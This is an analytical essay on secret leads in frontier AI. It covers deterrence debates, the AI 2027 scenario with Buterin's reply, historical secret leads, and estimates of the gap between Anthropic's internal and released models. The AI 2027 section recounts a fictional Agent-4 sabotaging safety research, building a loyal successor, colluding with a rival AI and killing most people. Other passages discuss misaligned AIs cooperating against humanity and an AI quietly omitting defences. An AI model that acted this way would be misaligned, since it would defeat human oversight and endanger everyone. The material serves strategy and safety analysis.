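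Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an obvious attack. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must know what is happening inside the rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues name "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, as the main danger sign. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a person. This would be internal deployment, which is hard to see from outside. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are serving chatbot users or designing the next model.

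AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, centers its criticism on the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. A state might attack without cause after seeing a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. Arnold's example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior US officials in January 2025. Spies would have to watch many laboratories at once, and their work would look much like an attempt to steal the technology. A state threatened with sabotage also has good reason to understate its progress, whereas Khrushchev had reason to exaggerate Soviet strength.

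Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, and that their proposals would reduce it. They recommend inspections, talks about which activities are unacceptable, and small early acts of sabotage that warn a rival before larger ones. This is a reasonable answer to critics who prefer an unregulated race, but it does not show that states could see enough for deterrence to work.

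Researchers also disagree about how states would obtain inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when its threat should apply. The state could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but that would be more dangerous. MIRI also doubts that a recursion makes a usable red line (a limit whose crossing triggers the response), because AI takes over research gradually and the last step might happen too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that vague limits can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a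 nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. But a recursion, unlike an attack on a power grid, might not be obvious once it happens.

Other critics doubt that the threat would be strong enough even with good information. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it, and points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja quote researchers at RAND who object that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. They reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also report that Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*,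 and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage.

MIRI's alternative is to limit things outsiders can see, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. Violations would be easier to detect, but the limits would also delay harmless uses of AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making a country's AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption, which would reduce the country's need to know exactly when an attack is coming.

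### Secrecy, openness and close rivals

Together, the models imply that secrecy and openness are both dangerous. A hidden lead does not deter a rival that underestimates it. But if capabilities are disclosed, rivals who learn that they are nearly level may abandon safety precautions, and a state that learns it will soon fall behind may attack while it still can.

In a decisive race, openness is most dangerous between close rivals, which is a particular problem for the balance-of-power argument. The objection about unreleased models is strongest if small leads quickly grow into large ones, which would also make a race decisive. If leads are short-lived and luck matters, a hidden model is less dangerous and publishing its capabilities is also safer.

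In the models, rivals either have information or lack it, but it also matters who receives the information and how detailed it is. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a data centre and report only whether it is building a forbidden kind of model, though they call the idea speculative. A rival could then learn that nobody was building such a model without learning who was ahead. A confidential report to a regulator would also avoid telling competitors how close they are, but it would do little to reassure a foreign government. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. This gives the laggard a reason not to race even when it knows exactly how far behind it is.

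## The AI 2027 scenario and Vitalik Buterin's reply

The formal models mostly treat lag, research speed and secrecy one at a time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) combines them in a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American laboratory whose unreleased models do more and more of its research.

Writing a scenario tests whether its claims fit together, because the writers have to decide who holds which model in which month. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, scrapped the first version and restarted, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. None of this shows how likely the story is, and each added detail makes the whole less likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth working out even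 if they are improbable. When the story came out, Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI that matches humans generally, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower.

AI 2027 follows an AI that turns against its makers. It does not cover a human owner who abuses a hidden lead in AI. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, took up that case in a separate piece about a chief executive who quietly seizes power.

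### What OpenBrain keeps inside

Until the end of 2026, OpenBrain behaves much like a real laboratory. It uses Agent-1 internally, then releases it in early 2026 because competitors have caught up with its previous public model. In January 2027, it withholds Agent-2, which might be able to copy itself to other servers and evade detection if it escaped. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason, but it mainly wants to use the model for research, and outsiders could not tell the two motives apart.

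In the table, research speed means OpenBrain's rate of progress on algorithms, compared with its rate if it used no AI.

| Date in the story | Best internal model | Research speed | What the public has | Governments and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5× | Agent-1 | Several rivals match the older Agent-0 |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 | 3× | Agent-1 and a cheaper version | A few dozen US officials know about Agent-2; China steals it |
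| March–June 2027 | Agent-3 | 4×, rising to 10× | No change | The US president sees an early Agent-3; allies know nothing |
| July–August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25× by August | Agent-3-mini | US rivals approach OpenBrain's January level; China is two months behind; close allies get limited access to Agent-3 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50× | Agent-3-mini | The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, from a leak |

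For the first half of 2027, the public has a model that is about a year old, and from March OpenBrain is two generations ahead of it. Agent-3-mini narrows the gap in July, but Agent-4 widens it again two months later. Britain's AI safety institute had an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but it learns nothing about Agent-2 or Agent-3 because the agreement defined deployment as external release.

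A lead of a given number of months also matters more as research speeds up. At 1.5 times the normal speed, two months of work on algorithms produce as much progress as three ordinary months. At 25 times, they produce as much as about four years. China has less computing power, and its models speed up its research only tenfold, so it is likely to fall further behind. This arithmetic overstates the overall gap somewhat, because about half of AI progress had previously come from computing power, which does not speed up in the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that very fast research soon runs into diminishing returns and physical limits. A follower could then catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage.

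In the darker of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it is sabotaging safety research. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The deal produces an AI called Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

### The defences Buterin expects

Buterin published a reply in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered many of its points there.

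Buterin accepts AI 2027's dates for the sake of argument and does not dispute that the leading AI might be hostile. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

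To defend against biological attack, Buterin proposes filtration, ventilation, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways of strengthening the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3, and even crude immune boosting by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. A disease that each patient would have passed to 15 people would then reach fewer than one, on average, and die out. Filters and lamps require money and installers but not advanced AI. Buterin also expects such a world to have a wearable device that makes and injects a treatment for an unknown infection. Inventing that device would probably require AI close to the frontier.

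He admits that these measures do not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). But he thinks partial protection could be enough, because an AI that already has a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

In computer security, Buterin expects defenders to win eventually because developers will be able to run AI bug-finders on their code before they release it. His evidence is thin, consisting of a chart of falling error rates from an AI-generated survey. He also concedes that if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker would find many flaws at first, so defenders again need a public model nearly as thorough as the hidden one. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, is a partial exception. If the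 proof is sound and the specification rules out a type of flaw, even a stronger attacker cannot find that flaw in the program. But Buterin notes that people often struggle to specify what they want a program to do.

Buterin's defence against persuasion depends most on near-frontier AI. He wants people to have a loyal assistant that runs on their own device, and cites as an early example a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for rumours and scams. Against a superintelligent persuader, the assistant would itself have to be superintelligent, though "slightly less" so. Since few people could get one in time, he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers at key companies. He also favours a more fragmented internet, which doesn't require AI.

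Buterin does not reject the objection from unreleased models. He writes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He wants to prevent such a lead through publicly provided AI, more transparency from laboratories and a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He is also wary of efforts to restrict open models, and Kokotajlo agreed with him about this.

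### Who builds the defences, and when

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story in about five pages, continuing to 2035. He predicted that this version would run into trouble over the assistants that protect officials from persuasion, because nobody outside the leading companies could build them before 2028. By then, OpenBrain and its AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. They could do this without violence by buying competitors, driving them out of business with better products or lobbying for rules that stop them.

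Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too big for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly improving itself. At least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making it trustworthy to take more than three months. If he is right, the most careful company would fall too far behind to help.

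Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeover, answered that a six-month delay seems fine when factories and other infrastructure take years to build. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, he expects a long attack time. That is plausible for an attack by robot armies, but in the story OpenBrain's AI first wins the government's trust and gets its help building the weapons. A defender with trustworthy AI would have to persuade officials before they hand over control, so it would have months rather than years.

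Technical ability is not enough to guarantee a defence either. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He argued that if defences automatically kept pace with threats, such a tool should have existed before the problem did.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that if the leader's AI also designed the defences, it could leave out the important ones or build them badly. Davidson suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for their own 50, and treating a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that managers would act on such a warning. He said that when OpenAI neglects reforms that would limit its own power, the public does not conclude that it is malicious. He accepted that the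 check could work if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he expected the leadership to trust it.

Even several equally strong AIs might not protect people. Demski thought that hundreds of companies could end up with similar AIs because they would train them on similar data with similar methods. The researcher Lukas Finnveden expected a group of misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and share what they gained, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the story. Davidson replied that one of them might prefer to expose the others for a reward from humans. Finnveden supported offering such deals but thought people would probably fail to make them generous and credible. Davidson's hope seems reasonable while people can still check the AIs' claims, but weaker once nobody can judge which AI is telling the truth.

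### Defences that need no frontier model

Buterin answers the question of timing well for defences that people can start on now. They can install air filters and lamps, isolate critical computers and keep police forces under local control without waiting for Agent-3. OpenBrain cannot interfere with work that others finish before 2027.

The difficulty is getting these protections in place quickly enough. Buterin relies on the scenario's extraordinary economic growth to explain how they could spread within a few years, but according to Kokotajlo, the AIs that drive this growth in 2028 and 2029 belong almost entirely to OpenBrain and its Chinese rival. Defenders can build slowly before the boom, or quickly during it with help from the AIs they are trying to guard against. Starting early makes sense either way, but the 18-fold reduction in transmission assumes widespread adoption, and people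 rarely pay for protection on that scale before a disaster.

In the scenario, people defending software have more help than Kokotajlo's challenge implies. From July 2027 the public can use Agent-3-mini, which is better than a typical OpenBrain employee and costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3. Companies could use it to fix a lot of code before the end of the year. But the model would arrive five months after Agent-2 is stolen, and the full Agent-3 might still find flaws that the smaller model misses.

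Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be more like a messy war than the swift extermination in the story, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save words. He also agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack. But he distinguished surviving an attack from winning the war. France, for example, might protect its power grid against a superintelligent hacker and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. Buterin's defences therefore weaken the claim that a hidden model could cause great damage more than the claim that it could dominate everyone.

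### The story and the events of 2026

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It also corrected the assumption that matters most for a balance of power, which is how far the leading company is ahead. The scenario puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but the project estimated that the top US companies were zero to two months apart. Kokotajlo had said that a gap within three months would make him more optimistic, although he meant the gap during rapid self-improvement, when small leads may grow. One reader of the assessment, who admitted having no inside knowledge, guessed that customers were getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff.

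By November the forecast had changed direction. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

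The size of the speed-up is uncertain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it judged the difficulty of the test questions. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this, so outsiders cannot fully check one of the best available estimates of how much unreleased AI contributes to research. METR studied only Anthropic, so its figures do not show whether Anthropic was pulling away from its rivals or all of them had sped up.

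AI 2027 was too cautious in its forecasts about hacking. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, which follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, found in 2026 that most capability forecasts were running late but security forecasts were not. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's security testers said had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026, nine months before the fictional company OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in the scenario.

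Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and in June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. In the story, by contrast, only OpenBrain and some officials have Agent-2 at first, the US Defense Department values it as an advantage in cyberwarfare, and the public waits six months for something as good. Buterin can cite Anthropic's decision as evidence that a leader may choose to strengthen other people's defences. But Anthropic's rivals were close behind at the time, and OpenBrain also releases its models fairly promptly when its rivals are close. OpenBrain starts withholding its models for a long period only in January 2027, so the real releases of 2026 do not contradict the story.

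## Three historical leads that were secret or temporary

As far as outsiders know, no laboratory has ever held the kind of lead that *AI 2027* describes. But governments and companies have held secret technical leads before, and the records of some are now public. The cases here are the American monopoly on atomic bombs, a codebreaking method that IBM kept secret for about twenty years, and a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They are not a representative sample, because nobody can study a lead that stayed secret.

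### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. After Hiroshima the world knew about the lead, but hardly anyone knew its size. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bombs under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). President Truman didn't learn the state of the stockpile until 1947. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) quotes a witness who remembered that Truman "looked grim and gray". Military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

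The US Department of Energy released official counts in 1993. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher counts, but the arsenal was far below 400 by either count.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The bombs were also hard to use. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the monopoly, only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them until mid-1948. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could assemble two a day, so the official 1948 stockpile would have taken 25 days to assemble. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack late that year, no crew hit the target, and half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100 feet.

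Soviet spies probably knew most of this, including the number of bombs. The secrecy worked better against Americans. The US military's Joint Intelligence Committee had to forecast the course of a war with the Soviet Union without considering atomic attacks, because nobody had told it when they would happen or how large they would be.

In a secret 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target in 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They still did not expect it to force a surrender, and they thought the Soviet army would be able to advance rapidly into Western Europe. The Western powers had about ten divisions there, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern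 Europe and well over a hundred more at home.

The monopoly also did not stop Stalin from challenging the United States over Berlin. On 24 June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western sectors of the city. The United States sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, but these could not carry atomic bombs, and the Soviets probably knew that too. Western aircraft then supplied the city for almost a year. Soviet forces mostly left them alone, although jamming their radar alone would have done much to defeat the airlift. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without preventing the creation of a West German state.

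*The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes some of this caution to the bomb, but the evidence is indirect. Soviet leaders clearly feared an atomic attack, and Stalin said in 1950 that even a few bombs could destroy Moscow. However, there is little record of how they weighed the danger during the blockade. The study quotes the historian David Holloway, who concluded that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. On his account, the four-year monopoly gave the United States only modest leverage.

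Some people wanted the United States to use its lead while it lasted. Bertrand Russell hoped it could threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy (Perkins 1994). Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately favoured an atomic first strike, according to FBI records that the journalist Thomas Maier describes. In 1947, a government board that evaluated the 1946 Bikini atomic tests recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets so that he would consider them carefully. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that preventive war had wide support among officers but never became policy. The best-known public appeals for it, by General Orvil Anderson and Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, came in 1950, after the monopoly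 had ended, and the Air Force removed Anderson from his post.

Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into those years, so a diary from the time is better evidence. In July 1948, a month into the blockade, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. According to the commission chairman's diary, quoted in Wellerstein (2025), Truman replied, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He refused the request two days later. But that September he told military leaders that he would order the bomb's use if he had to, and he tacitly approved a policy that left the decision to the president alone.

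### How the monopoly ended

In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days later, almost four years ahead of the CIA's best guess. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) points out that the estimates had become worse with study. In 1946 the analysts had said only that the bomb would come some time between 1950 and 1953.

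The analysts' main mistake concerned uranium. Pre-war geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, so they assumed that the programme had to be slow. But an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when total US production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, was useful only for making uranium metal. It implied far more uranium than the surveys indicated, but the analysts trusted the surveys. They also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had stolen some of its results and knew that a bomb would work.

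The United States discovered the test only because the Air Force had begun routine flights with air filters that spring. On 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust. The CIA's analysts knew so little about this work that on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, they again gave mid-1953 as the likely date for a first Soviet bomb, according to Burr (2009).

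In Fearon's model of bargaining, a state that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to attack early. American leaders expected to keep their nuclear monopoly until about 1953, and this mistake may have made it easier for Truman to wait. It also left them less prepared for the Soviet test in 1949. The surprise contributed to a call for massive military spending in 1950, and the Soviet bomb made Stalin more confident about supporting North Korea's invasion of the South.

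### A secret that strengthened a cipher

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages from cash machines. With technical advice from the NSA, IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that it contained a hidden weakness. Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

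DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. Each round mixes in part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, each of which turns six bits into four. An attacker who tries to trace one message through the rounds soon can't continue, because unknown key bits affect the input to every table. Differential cryptanalysis instead traces the difference between two messages, which the attacker knows at the start. The same key bits are mixed into both messages, so they cancel out of the difference. The tables produce some output differences more often than others. For one input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs give the same output difference. An attacker who finds a chain of such likely differences through the cipher can test it on many pairs of messages and work out parts of the key.

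IBM's team knew this method by 1974 and designed the tables against it. They allowed no output difference to occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, which limits the odds at each table to one in four. They also arranged the connections so that any chain must pass through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 over the twelve rounds an attacker has to predict. If the tables are treated as independent, the chance that a pair of messages follows the whole chain is less than one in 270 billion.

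After talks with the NSA, the designers kept the method secret because it worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the United States' advantage in cryptography. Outsiders did not find it until about 1990. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a later version. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, published their own papers soon after. Their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, says that Coppersmith told them about IBM's earlier discovery only shortly before it went to press.

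The hidden lead therefore lasted about sixteen years, and it protected banks and their customers from an attack they had never heard of. Coppersmith has an interest in telling the story this way, but his critics' own work supports him. Biham and Shamir's best attack on DES needed the machine that held the key to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. That is fewer than the 72 quadrillion possible keys, but still too many for a practical attack on a bank.

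Users of DES could not have checked any of this in 1977. An agency with the same secret knowledge could have weakened the cipher instead, and the published tables would have looked just as arbitrary. The protection also covered only users of DES. The designers of FEAL did not have the warning, and the secrecy helped American codebreakers because other people's ciphers stayed vulnerable.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

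The NSA's interest in other people's weaknesses had a worse outcome with EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years. CyberScoop reported that a former US official told the Washington Post it had brought in "unreal" intelligence. Some NSA staff thought the tool was so powerful that they wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*. The agency kept the flaw secret until it learned that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool.

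The NSA then warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding a ransom. It reached at least 150 countries, as Fortune (2017) reported, and infected more than 300,000 computers. The patch had been available for at least six weeks, but many owners had not installed it, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Six weeks after WannaCry, the NotPetya attack used the same flaw, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017).

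Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and blamed the government for "stockpiling" flaws. His own company had made the faulty software, but the criticism has some merit. If the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, most of the vulnerable computers would probably have been repaired or replaced by 2017. The agency would also have lost five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge.

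In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, these victims had no lag to overcome. Microsoft had already done the difficult work, and they lost because their defence time was too long. An earlier warning would have helped only those who acted on it. DES users had an easier task because the protection was part of the cipher from the start, so nobody had to install it later.

### How far the cases apply to AI

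A stolen AI model resembles EternalBlue more than the atomic bomb. According to Burr, espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The model's owner benefits from copying too. A laboratory with enough computing power can start thousands of copies of a new model within hours, whereas the United States could prepare two bombs a day. The shortages that limited the American monopoly would therefore do little to hinder an attack on computer networks, though they would still constrain one that needed factories or an army.

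These leads lasted between four and sixteen years, compared with six months of internal use for GPT-4. A shorter lead gives a laboratory less time to exploit it, but also gives defenders less time to respond, and many Windows users failed to install a free update within six weeks. EternalBlue exploited a single flaw, and a model that finds thousands would leave the same users with far more updates to install.

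The largest difference is that an atomic bomb does not help to design the next one. American factories built more bombs each year, but those bombs did not slow the Soviet programme or make American physicists think faster. An AI model that does research can widen its owner's lead, and Bostrom's argument about decisive advantage depends on that effect. America's failure to dominate the world in 1949 is therefore only weak evidence that a leading laboratory would fail too.

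Hidden progress in AI may also be harder to detect. The Soviet test scattered radioactive dust across the Pacific, but training a model leaves no such trace. Hiroshima had also shown every rival that a bomb was possible, while an unreleased model gives rivals no such proof. Even with physical evidence, American analysts predicted that the Soviet bomb would come years later than it did.

Finally, a civilian commission held the stockpile of atomic bombs, so the armed forces had to ask for them, and an elected president could refuse. In an AI company, by contrast, the same executives usually control the model, decide who may use it and profit from its use.

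## Measurements of the gap between internal and released models

Some AI laboratories publish figures on unreleased models within weeks, whereas the US government waited more than forty years to publish its early bomb counts. But there are few such figures, and nearly all the detailed ones concern Anthropic. They show either how long the public waits for a model or how much better the best internal model is than the best released one. A long wait does not imply a large lead, because a laboratory may hold a model back for months if it improves too little on the last one to justify a launch, or release a far stronger one after six weeks.

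### Model 2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the fullest public account of an unreleased model. Published on 14 August, it assesses the models the company had on 15 July, including two it had not released. Model 1 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the strongest Anthropic models available outside the company, and Model 2 was somewhat better than either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

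Anthropic's staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for programming, long autonomous tasks, and generating data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that some of this is training data, so a model that is never released can still help build commercial models.

Two sets of scores compare Model 2 with the earlier models. Anthropic's capability index combines the results of many standard tests into a single number, and CoBench measures how well a model does on real research and engineering tasks from inside the company.

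| | Capability index | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's human researchers | – | 85% |

The index scores and the human result come from *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, which credits the index scores to an online user called prinz. The models' CoBench results come from *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi, who also gives Model 2's lead on the index as 1.5 points, which matches prinz's scores.

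Model 2 is only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, but on CoBench it is 12.5 percentage points ahead, which is more than a third of the distance between Mythos 5 and the human researchers. thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not bother to give an internal tool a full range of general skills. If that is right, the gap was widest in AI research, where a lead is most likely to help a developer get further ahead. But 12.5 points on one company's private test is weak evidence for a general conclusion, particularly since Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview on that test despite scoring higher on the index.

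Anthropic wrote of Model 2 that it did "not currently have plans to release this model externally". It told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and never intends to release. thezvi thought Model 2 might also be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Anthropic's lack of current plans doesn't reliably predict what the public will eventually get. 新智元 pointed out that Anthropic had said much the same about Mythos Preview in April, two months before it released a model of that class.

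### Converting index points into weeks

To express a lead on the index as time, one divides it by the rate at which Anthropic's scores have been rising. The index rose by 2.38 points between Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and Mythos 5, which followed about two months later. At that pace, Model 2's lead of 1.5 points is worth

1.5 ÷ 2.38 × 2 months ≈ 1.3 months, or about 38 days.

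Two models are a small sample for estimating a trend. METR later fitted a trend to many more of Anthropic's models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the slope of that trend as 29 points a year, at which a 1.5-point lead equals about 19 days. METR also estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The earlier pace was therefore about 15 points a year, at which the same lead equals 36 days. thezvi's own conversion, about a month, lies between these results.

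The recent, faster pace is the better guide to how soon a released model will match Model 2, while the older pace shows how large the lead is relative to ordinary progress in 2024 and 2025.

By November, a newer unreleased model, Model 4, could be compared with public ones. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) reports that it scored 178.6 in METR's appendix, compared with 174.5 for the public Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for the public Mythos 5.1.

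| Assumed pace | Model 2 over Mythos 5 (1.5 points) | Model 4 over Opus 5.5 (4.1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 29 points a year (since October 2025) | 19 days | 52 days |
| 15 points a year (before October 2025) | 36 days | 98 days |

Anthropic may have recalculated the index between August and November, so Model 2's August score may not be comparable with Model 4's. Leads within each set of scores are safer to use. On the November chart, dprkay compared Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 with the public models that had the same dates, and estimated each gap at 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks. dprkay inferred from the shared dates that each pair came from the same original training run. If so, the gap would measure the gain from some further training, which is smaller than the gain from a new model generation.

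Anthropic based its index on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research group Epoch AI, which also combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic calculates its version separately and distinguishes it from Epoch's public leaderboard in the system card for Mythos Preview (the technical document that accompanies the model). Epoch's growth rate cannot be used to convert Anthropic's 1.5 points into time, because the size of a point on each scale depends on which tests and models enter the calculation. If one Epoch point represented as much progress as two of Anthropic's, dividing the 1.5 points by Epoch's yearly growth would make the lead look twice as long as it is. Epoch also cannot test a model that Anthropic keeps to itself.

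The rate is uncertain even within Anthropic's series. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, and that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. *Overview*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives Anthropic's own earlier estimates as 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on when the faster trend is assumed to begin. The same lead in points would last less than half as long at the highest of these rates as at the lowest.

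dprkay also found that the data fit fairly well with a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If progress comes partly in jumps, an average rate can mislead. The public might catch up on the day of the next large release, or wait much longer than 19 days for it.

### How long models stay internal

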